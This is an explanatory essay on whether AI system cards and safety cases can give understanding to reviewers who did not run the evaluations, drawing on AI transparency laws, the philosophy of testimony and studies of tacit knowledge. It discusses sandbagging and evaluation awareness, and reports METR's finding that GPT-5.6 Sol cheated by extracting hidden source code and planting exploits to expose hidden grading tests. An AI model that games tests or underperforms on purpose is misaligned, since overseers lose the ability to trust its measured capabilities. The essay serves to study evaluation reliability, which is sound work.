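# Whether Safety Cases and System Cards Can Convey Understanding to Reviewers Who Did Not Run the Evaluations

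## What safety cases and system cards are, and who has to judge them

Before AI developers release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour and write up what they found. The best-known type of write-up is the system card, a public report on a released AI system that covers its tests, results and safeguards. Some developers also write risk reports and safety cases, which argue for a conclusion about how dangerous the system is. Most of the people who have to judge these documents took no part in the tests. They may be executives deciding whether to release a model, outside experts, government officials, or members of the public who want to know whether to worry.

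A reviewer who did not run the evaluations might understand why the conclusion holds well enough to say which changes in the evidence would overturn it. Another might learn only that the developer believes the system is safe. The difference is easy to miss because both could repeat the same conclusion afterwards.

### The documents and their origins

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. Evaluations took on a formal role from September 2023, when AI companies began to publish policies on severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks and need stronger safeguards. Companies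 use evaluations to find out whether a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, included trials of how much it helped novices, a test of how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions.

System cards developed from the model card, a short, readable document that explains what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), researchers first proposed model cards in 2018. Meta later argued that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product and cannot be judged from the model alone, so documentation should cover the whole system. Companies now use overlapping names for these documents and share no common format. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google publishes model cards,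 and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose.

In a risk report, a developer argues from evidence to a stated level of risk, such as "very low". These reports are tied to companies' own risk policies, which require them to reach a verdict as well as run tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, commits the company to recording why it finds a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. A reader would need to know those conditions to understand the verdict. OpenAI makes a looser commitment about publication, which is to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches.

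The safety case is much older. Britain formally introduced it for the nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building adopted it later. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The definition used in the older industries requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case", so a safety case that only its writers can follow does not meet it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases for AI a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added them to their safety policies.

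Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases keep much of the original method. Engineers in the older industries maintain a safety case from the first design until they retire the system, and it shapes what they build. AI developers mostly use theirs to justify a finished model at release. This can lead to what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a document rubber-stamps a decision and has little to do with how anyone managed the risk.

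### From a test run to a release decision

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model cannot help a novice do X, where X is something dangerous. The example and its numbers are invented, but one of the risk tiers in OpenAI's framework depends on a similar question: whether a model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

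The test team writes 50 tasks that a novice attempting X would have to complete, and has the model try each one ten times. This produces 500 transcripts, each a full record of what the model wrote and did in one run. A grader reviews the transcripts and marks 90 runs as successes, a score of 18 per cent. The team had decided beforehand that a score under 20 per cent would mean no real help to a novice. The system card therefore includes a table row, "Assistance with X: 18% (threshold 20%)", and below it a sentence concluding that the model does not meaningfully help novices with X. The executives read that sentence and approve the release.

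Now suppose that the model refused to try in 100 of the 500 runs. The team counted these runs as failures, which is defensible because the model gave no help. But a refusal is poor evidence of inability, and a determined user might find a way around it. Without the refusals, the score is 90 out of 400, or 22.5 per cent, which is above the threshold. The testers know about the refusals because they have seen the transcripts. A reviewer, meaning anyone who must judge a safety document without having run the evaluations it reports, starts from the table. The table reduces the 500 transcripts to a single number, and the reviewer can't tell from that number how the team counted the refusals.

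The score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A team that gave the same model better tools, or twenty attempts at each task, might have recorded a higher score. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-off elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. But the claim that X "cannot help a novice" sets an upper bound on the model's ability. Supporting that claim takes more than the test result, usually a safety margin together with a judgement that the testers tried hard enough. OpenAI reports that it applies such margins, and that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Practice varies across the industry, and METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies.

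The models themselves add a further difficulty, because they may be able to tell that they are being tested and change how they behave (evaluation awareness), or may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). The lowest of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control already covers a model that can recognise a test when prompted to and may subtly underperform when instructed. The next tier covers models that can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of their written reasoning. A model that sandbagged on the X tasks could produce the same 18 per cent as a model that found them hard. The transcripts might contain signs of sandbagging, though a capable enough model might leave none.

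### Four kinds of reader

Reviewers differ in what they have to decide and in how far past the table they can get.

| Reader | What the reader decides | What the reader usually gets to see |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff outside the test team | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards | The report or a briefing on it; can question the testers and, in principle, open the transcripts |
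| Outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the developer's conclusion is sound; their advice seldom binds the developer | Drafts and unpublished detail, as far as the agreement allows; sometimes the authors |
| Regulators | Whether the developer has met its legal duties, and whether to investigate | The published documents and any confidential filings that the law requires |
| The public, including researchers, journalists and customers | Whether to use the system, believe the developer or press for stricter rules | The published document, after redactions |

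The reviewers include company staff, and those with the most authority over a release can be far removed from the test runs. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk for the purposes of EU law. A director can ask for a transcript but may not know which of the 500 to ask for.

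Outside experts can be both testers and reviewers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that OpenAI's system cards describe evaluations by METR and by Apollo, another outside evaluator. Such a group knows its own tests firsthand but, like other readers, has to rely on what the system card says about everything else.

### The laws that rely on these documents

Developers began publishing system cards voluntarily. Documents like these are now used for oversight under three sets of rules, one in the European Union and two in American states.

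The European instrument is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories submit a "Safety and Security Model Report" on each covered model to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI undertakes to revise its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, and to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. METR's excerpt from the code shows that signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The central claim of a model report will therefore often have the same negative form as the claim about X.

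The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a "transparency report" no later than the day they release a new model, and a system card that contains the required information qualifies. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less does not have to report anything about tests. It has to give only its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

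Larger developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their own safety policies. A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Because only summaries are required, the table row and the sentence under it in the invented example might well be enough. The disclosure provisions don't require developers to publish prompts, numbers of attempts, transcripts or the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion. They encourage developers to match the best practice in the industry but don't require it.

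SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That should deter fabrication, but it probably would not apply to the 18 per cent figure, which is correct and which honest people reached by a defensible method. Developers may also redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

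Large developers report risk from models they use only internally through a separate process. They send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but that provision was removed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

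New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's section on public documents, published by the New York State Senate as *Transparency requirements* (2026), follows California's almost word for word, including the summaries, the redactions and the acceptance of a system card. It is slightly stricter about the safety policy that a large developer must publish, which must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic.

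The larger differences are in enforcement. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalties for large developers at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can incur these penalties by failing to follow its own published policy. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, will receive quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

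DIGIT will be a full reviewer, but it made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety policies, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits.

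### What a reader would have to be able to do

All of these rules rest on the assumption that a reader can learn something useful from the document. That depends on three separate abilities, and a document can support one well and another hardly at all.

A reader may not be able to learn from a system card what the testers did. For the claim about X, the reader would need to know which version of the model they tested, how many attempts it had, what tools it could use and how they counted refusals. A longer system card could include all of this, but a developer might leave it out to save space, to protect a secret, or because nobody on the team thought it worth mentioning.

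*Can the reader see why the result supports the conclusion?* The reader needs an argument they can follow, because even a complete description of the method would not settle this. Someone could know every setting of the test and still not know why the threshold is 20 per cent, or why these 50 tasks represent what a novice would face in practice.

*Can the reader tell when the result does not support the conclusion?* The reader needs some sense of what could have gone wrong and what the document would look like if it had. In the example, the reader would have to think of refusals without prompting from the table, realise that counting them differently might push the score past the threshold, and ask how many there were. Sandbagging is harder to detect, because the reported score could be the same with or without it. A reader who can do none of this may still be right to accept the developer's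 conclusion, but would accept a wrong one just as readily.

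## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

A reviewer who accepts a conclusion because the developer wrote it is relying on testimony, the philosophers' word for learning something from what another person says or writes. People get much of their knowledge this way. Someone whose colleague says that this afternoon's meeting is off can know this without checking the calendar. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can be passed on in the same way. If it can't, a reviewer could believe every sentence of a truthful system card and still not understand why the model is safe.

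The standard view is that understanding cannot be passed on by telling. Linda Zagzebski writes that understanding "cannot be given to another person at all" except indirectly, when a good teacher recreates the conditions in which a student may come to understand (quoted in Malfatti 2019, *On Understanding and Testimony*). Alison Hills accepts that testimony can justify a belief but thinks it is usually a poor way to gain understanding. Hazlett's survey of the debate, *Understanding and Testimony*, calls this position pessimism. Pessimists accept that people learn from explanations but claim that speakers cannot transmit understanding the way they can transmit knowledge of a fact, while optimists think they sometimes can.

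### What it takes to understand why

Hills describes understanding in terms of what a person can do. Someone who understands why a house burned down can follow another person's explanation of the fire and restate it in their own words. Given the reasons, such as a bare wire against dry timber, they can conclude that a fire was likely. They can also work out what would have happened if the wall had been brick or the power had been off. Someone who has only memorised the sentence "faulty wiring caused the fire" can repeat it but could not work out what difference a brick wall would have made.

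*Education and the Transmission of Understanding* (Greco, 2018) defends an account, going back to Aristotle, on which understanding something means having systematic knowledge of what depends on what. For example, a house fire may have depended on an explosion, on the house being wooden, and on the owner's wish to collect the insurance. A person understands the fire more deeply if they know the more fundamental of these dependences, and more broadly if they know more kinds of them.

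The choice between these accounts affects the dispute about testimony. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, and people can gain knowledge by being told things, then a speaker may only have to say more to convey it. If understanding is a set of abilities, saying more might not help.

Malfatti offers a third account, in which people understand a fact when it fits with the rest of what they believe. A fact can fail to fit because they could not have derived it from their other beliefs, because it contradicts one of them, or because it is unconnected to them. Another person can supply missing information, but only the hearer can rearrange their own beliefs around it.

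Duncan Pritchard uses an example to test whether knowing why differs from understanding why. A firefighter tells a small child that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child believes it but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that the child does not understand why the house burned down. Hazlett considers a person in much the same position and thinks they could just as naturally say that they don't really *know* why it burned down. The disagreement is partly about words, but neither person could say what change to the wiring would have prevented the fire, and a reviewer of a safety document needs to be able to answer questions of that kind.

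### The arguments against understanding by testimony

Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, compares two principles. The first says that a hearer who believes what a knowledgeable speaker says, and has no standing reason to doubt it, comes to know it too. Philosophers who reject this principle have had to construct elaborate counterexamples. The second replaces "know" with "understand", and it fails every day in ordinary classrooms. As an undergraduate, Gordon believed each point of the lectures on anomalous monism, a theory of the mind, on the professor's word, but did not understand the theory until drawing several diagrams at home.

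Pessimists have several explanations for failures like this. Pritchard and others appeal to effort:

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that a person gets by testimony is an intellectual achievement.
3. So nobody can get understanding by testimony.

Critics dispute both premises. Some understanding takes no effort, as when someone comes home to a shredded pillow and finds the dog chewing a piece of it. Kenneth Boyd uses such "easy" cases to argue that a speaker can sometimes transmit understanding, since one missing fact may be enough for a hearer who already has the right background. And learning a fact by testimony can be hard work, because the hearer needs the concepts to grasp what the speaker means and has to judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere.

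Boyd's reply shows that pessimism is too sweeping, but it applies only to hearers with the right background. Malfatti discusses a case in which an angel tells Isaac Newton that gravity is an effect of curved space-time. Newton believes the angel but lacks the concepts and mathematics to use the information. Readers of a system card also differ in background. An experienced tester who learns that a model refused 100 of 500 runs may see at once that the reported score could be too low, while a company director could believe the same sentence and infer nothing from it.

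Another argument is that a reliable person's word gives the hearer a good reason to believe a claim, but that reason is not part of why the claim is true. In Zagzebski's view, understanding means seeing how the parts of a thing relate to one another and to the whole, and this may require maps or diagrams as well as sentences. A hearer who accepts a series of statements on trust could end up with many true beliefs without understanding how they connect.

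Hazlett replies that this argument treats testimony as a single assertion that the hearer believes. Speakers also explain things, often with comparisons and analogies, and hearers ask questions. Such an explanation can still count as testimony, because the hearer accepts it only while the speaker seems credible, can refer a doubter back to the speaker for the evidence, and may blame the speaker if it turns out to be wrong. Greco similarly argues that a series of history lectures is a kind of extended testimony about what caused what, so if understanding is knowledge of a system of causes, students can acquire it from the lecturer's word.

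These replies show that telling can succeed, but not that it does so reliably. Gordon's professor gave an accurate explanation to willing students, and many of them still missed the point. Gordon therefore looks beyond assertion to the questions and exchanges that let a speaker find the false belief or missing connection holding a particular hearer back. Someone writing a system card can explain as well as any lecturer, but can't see where each reader has gone wrong.

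Stating the reasons along with a conclusion may not be enough to give a reader understanding. Jones and Schroeter (2014) defend the view that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons, and they report that Hills agrees. She still denies that the hearer gains understanding, because someone can know what the reason is without being able to use it. The argument is that understanding consists at least partly of abilities, and telling someone something can't give them an ability. Malfatti gives the example of a person who sits beside a pool, believes everything an instructor says about backstroke, and still can't swim.

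Hazlett thinks instead that the abilities result from understanding. A person can predict the effects of a climate policy *because* they understand climate change. If that is right, a speaker might convey the understanding and the abilities would follow. Hazlett also doubts that every ability takes practice. The cook Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done a piece of meat is by comparing its firmness with that of the muscle below the thumb, which changes as the thumb touches each finger in turn. A listener can do this at the first attempt.

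The abilities can serve as a test of a reviewer's understanding, because both sides expect a person who understands to have them. For this purpose, it doesn't much matter whether the abilities are part of understanding or only follow from it.

Some pessimists argue that telling cannot pass on understanding, because understanding requires a sense of something falling into place that no speaker can transmit. Hazlett answers that this feeling usually follows understanding something difficult and does not occur in easy cases. He also warns that people tend to overestimate how well they understand experts. A reviewer's report that a safety document "made sense" is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer understood it.

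The oldest argument that telling cannot pass on understanding comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates imagines a jury that hears about something only an eyewitness could know. The jurors reach the correct verdict from hearsay, but they lack *episteme*, a Greek word that many translators render as "understanding". If understanding required direct acquaintance, almost no reviewer could understand an evaluation. But people understand the causes of wars they never saw and physical processes that nobody can see. Greco adds that students do chemistry experiments mainly to learn how to run experiments, since they could learn the results from a book. A reviewer who has never run an evaluation may lack that practical skill, along with whatever the testers know but have not written down, and still understand why a reported result supports a conclusion.

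### Speakers who do not understand

Malfatti argues in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019) that a speaker can sometimes help others understand something without understanding it first. The argument relies on the example of Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that people are causing climate change. When her principal asks her to teach a seminar on the subject, she studies the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and teaches what they contain, because she thinks it is her duty to present the scientific consensus.

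Lilith understands the *theory* of human-caused climate change. She knows its claims and how they depend on one another, and she can draw inferences from it and apply it to new cases, for example by predicting what will happen to a retreating glacier if emissions continue. She can also describe what the world would be like if the theory were true, and use its mechanisms to explain rising seas. But she doesn't understand climate change itself, because she rejects the best account of it. Her students believe what she teaches and question her when something puzzles them. Malfatti concludes that they can come to understand both the theory and climate change itself, even though their teacher understands only the theory.

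A developer might likewise ask someone who took no part in the tests to write the safety case. If that writer has mastered the argument, reviewers could learn from it even if the writer privately doubts that the system is safe. The reviewers would still depend on the test team having got things right, just as Lilith's students depended on the scientists behind the IPCC reports.

A greater danger for reviewers is the gap between understanding a theory and understanding the thing it describes. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. A person can understand that theory without understanding fire, because the theory is false. Hills holds that a person understands why something is so only if the explanation they grasp is true, though they need not know that it is true. De Losada argued in a talk at Oxford, *Understanding Requires Knowledge*, that they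 must also know it is true. On either view, a reviewer who has mastered a false safety argument still does not understand the system.

### Trusting, knowing and understanding that a risk is low

When a respected safety team correctly reports that the risk from its new model is low, a reader needs more than trust in the team to know that it is. Gordon retells a case from Jennifer Lackey in which a man called Bill is so infatuated with his neighbour that no evidence could make him doubt her. She tells him that she saw an orca, and she did. Bill's belief is true and came from a reliable person, yet he doesn't seem to know it, because he would have believed her regardless of the evidence. A reviewer who would accept any verdict from a particular developer is in Bill's position, even when the verdict is correct.

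How much a reader should check a claim depends partly on their relationship with the person making it. Greco distinguishes between sharing information within a group working together and bringing information into the group from outside. Colleagues can usually rely on each other's word. A customer talking to a car salesman or a manager interviewing a job applicant has to apply the stricter standards of someone gathering evidence. Company executives reading their own test team's report may be closer to the colleagues. Regulators and members of the public are closer to the car buyer, since the developer has a commercial interest in what they conclude.

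Rules can make it more reasonable to rely on someone's word. Greco's example is that patients can learn from doctors partly because professional rules help ensure that doctors are honest and competent. California's ban on materially false statements might similarly make it more reasonable for readers to rely on system cards.

A reader who has good reason to trust the team, and would stop trusting it if that reason disappeared, can know that the risk is low without understanding why. That may be enough for a customer deciding whether to use the product. It is less useful to a regulator, because the team's verdict applies to the system as tested. If the developer later connects the model to a new tool, a regulator who knows only the verdict has to ask for another. A regulator who understands why the risk was low can work out whether those reasons still apply, and is more likely to notice that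 a new verdict is needed before anyone offers one.

### Questions that test a reviewer's understanding

The abilities Hills describes can be turned into questions for anyone who has read a safety document. Answers like those below should worry the questioner.

| Ability | Question for the reviewer | An answer that suggests trust without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the explanation | Which result carries the conclusion? | The headline score, because it comes first |
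| Restate it | Why does that result matter, in your own words? | The summary sentence, slightly reworded |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | What result would reverse the conclusion? | "A worse one" |
| Do the same for a changed case | Does the conclusion still hold if the model gains a new tool? | "The developer would have told us if it didn't" |

The questions work only if the document does not already contain the answers. If the document lists every result that would reverse the conclusion, a reader can memorise the list, so the questioner should invent a case it does not discuss. "I can't tell from this document" can be a good answer if the reviewer can name the missing fact and explain how it would affect the conclusion. If no competent reader can answer the questions, the document is probably at fault.

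Suppose the developer in the invented example about X replaces its single table row with a full page. The developer explains there that a novice attempting X has to complete five stages in order, and that ten of the 50 tasks belong to each stage. The totals are the same, with 90 successes and 100 refusals in 500 runs. But the model failed all 100 runs at stage four, and none of those failures was a refusal. Outside specialists advised that a novice could not get past stage four without help. The developer concludes that the model does not meaningfully help novices with X.

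Two reviewers, Ruth and Daniel, read the whole page, and both accept the conclusion. When asked which result the conclusion depends on, Ruth points to the score of 18 per cent and says that 20 per cent or more would reverse it. Daniel points to the 100 failures at stage four. He says that a novice would still be stuck there even if the model doubled its successes at the other stages, which would raise the score to 36 per cent. A few successes at stage four would worry him even if the total stayed the same.

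They also differ about the new tool. Ruth says it depends on how far the tool raises the score, while Daniel asks whether the tool helps with stage four. The developer then adds the tool and runs the tasks again, and the model succeeds in 80 runs at the other stages and five at stage four. The score has fallen to 17 per cent, so Ruth thinks the case for safety is slightly stronger. Daniel sees that the five successes at stage four remove the main reason for believing the conclusion.

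Ruth was not careless to accept the original page. If the conclusion was true and she had good reason to trust the developer, she may well have known, as Daniel did, that the model gave novices no meaningful help.

Daniel's understanding also depends on testimony. He has not seen the runs, and if someone asked him how the developer knew that the model had failed at stage four, he would have to refer them to the developer. If the model had deliberately failed those 100 runs, he would have understood the developer's argument but been wrong about the model. He could recognize that deliberate failure would reverse the conclusion, but he could not rule it out from what he had read.

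## What the people who ran the tests know and the report leaves out

Before Daniel could read that the model had failed all 100 runs at stage four, someone on the test team had to decide what counted as a failure. Nearly every figure in a system card depends on decisions like that.

### From a pile of runs to one number

The team sets the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and picks which version of the model to test. That version may be older than the released model or lack its safeguards. After the runs, the team decides how to handle crashes and refusals, how to grade the remaining runs, and which transcripts a person should read. At some point it stops testing and writes up what it has.

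Suppose a team gives a model one attempt at each of 40 tasks. The model solves 12 and refuses four, the test software crashes during six, and the other 18 are ordinary failures. The report gives the score as 30 per cent, or 12 out of 40. Leaving out the crashes and refusals gives 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent. Had the model solved those ten tasks as well, it would have scored 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent. Refusals are the model's own behaviour, so the team could also count them as failures and leave out only the crashes, which gives 12 out of 34, or about 35 per cent.

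The 40 per cent is a fair compromise only if the ten missing tasks were about as hard as the other 30, and they may not have been. Long tasks give the software more time to crash, and a model may refuse the tasks closest to real danger, which are the ones a reader most wants to know about.

There is also the luck of which 40 tasks the team happened to set. Statisticians allow for this with a confidence interval. A standard one for percentages, the Wilson interval, contains every underlying success rate *p* that satisfies

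|0.30 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40)

The right-hand side is roughly how far a score on 40 tasks can differ from the true rate by chance, and the 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 per cent. For 12 out of 40, the interval runs from about 18 to 45 per cent. It does not reach 55 per cent because it is calculated from the team's count and covers only chance variation, not errors in the count itself.

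| What the reader might want | Calculation | Result | Can a reader of "30%" recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with crashes and refusals as failures | 12 ÷ 40 | 30% | Yes, though not the fact that the team counted this way |
| Score without those ten runs | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% | No |
| Score if the model would have solved all ten | 22 ÷ 40 | 55% | No |
| Range allowing for luck | Wilson interval on 12 of 40 | 18% to 45% | Only if the report also gives the number of tasks |

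How uncertain a score is depends heavily on the number of tasks. A score of 30 per cent could mean three out of ten tasks, with an interval of about 11 to 60 per cent, or 120 out of 400, with an interval of about 26 to 35 per cent.

A reader would have even less chance of working out how extra attempts would change the score. If the model had a 30 per cent chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would solve about 83 per cent of the tasks at least once in five independent attempts. If it could always solve the same 12 tasks and never the other 28, five attempts would leave the score at 30 per cent. The testers could run the tasks again to find out which case is closer to the truth, but the reader can't.

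The decision to stop testing can matter as much. Perhaps the team tried three prompts, scored 20, 25 and then 30 per cent, and ran out of time. A fourth prompt might well have done better. If all three had scored 30 per cent, the published figure would have been the same, but the team would have had more reason to think it had reached the model's limit.

Grading can also lower a score. If someone reads the 12 successful transcripts and finds that in three of them the model copied the answer from a file left in the test folder, the team might cut the score from 30 per cent to 22.5 per cent, or nine out of 40.

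### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR (2026) ran into a much larger version of this last problem in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

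METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work.

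METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Under that rule, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, but it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

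Discarding the cheating attempts moves the estimate from 11.3 hours to 71, far outside the reported interval of 5 to 40 hours. Someone who saw only the first estimate and its interval would think the interval covered the uncertainty. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a team that used different instructions might have had fewer doubtful runs.

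METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reviewer who took the 11.3 hours as the main basis for the conclusion would have been wrong.

Testers rely on some evidence that they never quantify. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and added that the result broadly matched its "qualitative impressions" of the model.

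 Those impressions came from working with the model. Readers learn that they matched the estimate but not what they were.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve both posts before publication. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of that review. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

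### What laboratories could not learn from papers

Sociologists call practitioners' unwritten know-how tacit knowledge. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition, which appears in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter to a reviewer because a better report would supply the missing knowledge only if the testers were able to write it down.

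The best-known evidence comes from laboratories' attempts to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported on interviews at seven British and five North American laboratories. Nobody he had spoken to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked there.

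The laser's electrodes show how a written description can mislead. The laboratory that supplied the design passed on equations for their shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The equations specified the electrodes' shape but not how rough the machining could be.

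Reviewers don't have to build anything. A later case is closer to their position because it began with doubts about a reported measurement.

For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had a quality factor of up to 400 million. The quality factor measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away, and it mattered to physicists choosing mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. No laboratory outside Moscow had measured much above 50 million, and some Western scientists had begun to doubt the Russian figures. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows a group in Glasgow that tried to repeat the measurements.

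In 1998 the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group tried twenty ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting past about 20 million. When they told him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him because they had watched him work. In June 1999, during another of his visits, they measured more than 100 million.

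The Glasgow scientists said they had mostly learned patience. Before, if several runs in a morning gave the same reading, they would have been tempted to take that as the answer. Chekhov would carry on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. He also showed them how to grease the thread that held the crystal, sometimes by running the thread across the bridge of his nose. Too much or too little grease lowered the reading, and nobody could say in words how much was right.

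The sapphire experiment closely resembles testing a model for a dangerous ability. Collins explains that mistakes in the experiment tend to make the reading too low, since energy can leak out in many ways but there are few ways to add it by accident. Poor elicitation likewise lowers a model's score. Three prompts could each score 30 per cent while the model's real limit is well above that, as with a morning of identical readings in Glasgow. Mistakes in AI tests can also make scores too high, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol showed, but a claim of safety is supported by a low score.

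The story also illustrates a risk of sending reviewers into laboratories. The Glasgow group trusted the Russian result before their own measurements supported it. The result turned out to be right, but a persuasive colleague with a wrong result might have convinced them too.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons design also depends on knowledge held by people, not just on documents, even though governments have spent decades and enormous sums on the science. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories for the study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict explosions. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it, and they sometimes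 didn't know why a program had given the right answer.

In the late 1980s, weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory used judgement to handle 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nick or scratch on some part mattered. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up, saying it was "too dynamic". Testers use similar judgement when they decide whether an odd run matters.

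MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive. Some caution about the interviews is reasonable because designers who feared a permanent ban on nuclear tests had a motive to say that computers and documents could not replace experienced people.

### The certainty trough

Testers who know about so many doubtful choices might be expected to doubt a result more than its readers do. MacKenzie thinks this is often true of technology, and in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) he rejects the idea that people trust a technology more the closer they are to it.

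His alternative is a curve that plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work of producing knowledge about it. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who do that work, because they know its compromises. It falls among people who use the technology or depend on it without producing the knowledge themselves, and this dip is the trough. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the technology or the institutions behind it.

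The weapons interviews support the left-hand side of the curve. The designers stressed how much their knowledge depended on judgement, even though outsiders regarded the design of ordinary nuclear weapons as settled. If the curve applied to AI, an executive or official who relies on system cards would probably be in the trough and feel surer of "30 per cent" than the person who watched six runs crash.

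Myanna Lahsen's study of climate modellers, *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), gives reasons to be careful with the curve. Lahsen observed and interviewed modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. Meteorologists who wanted to check the models complained of a "fortress mentality" among the modellers, in a passage quoted in *Truth Machines* (2006) on the sceptical blog Climate Audit. Testers can also be attached to their own evaluations, and an outside specialist might see a weakness they have stopped noticing.

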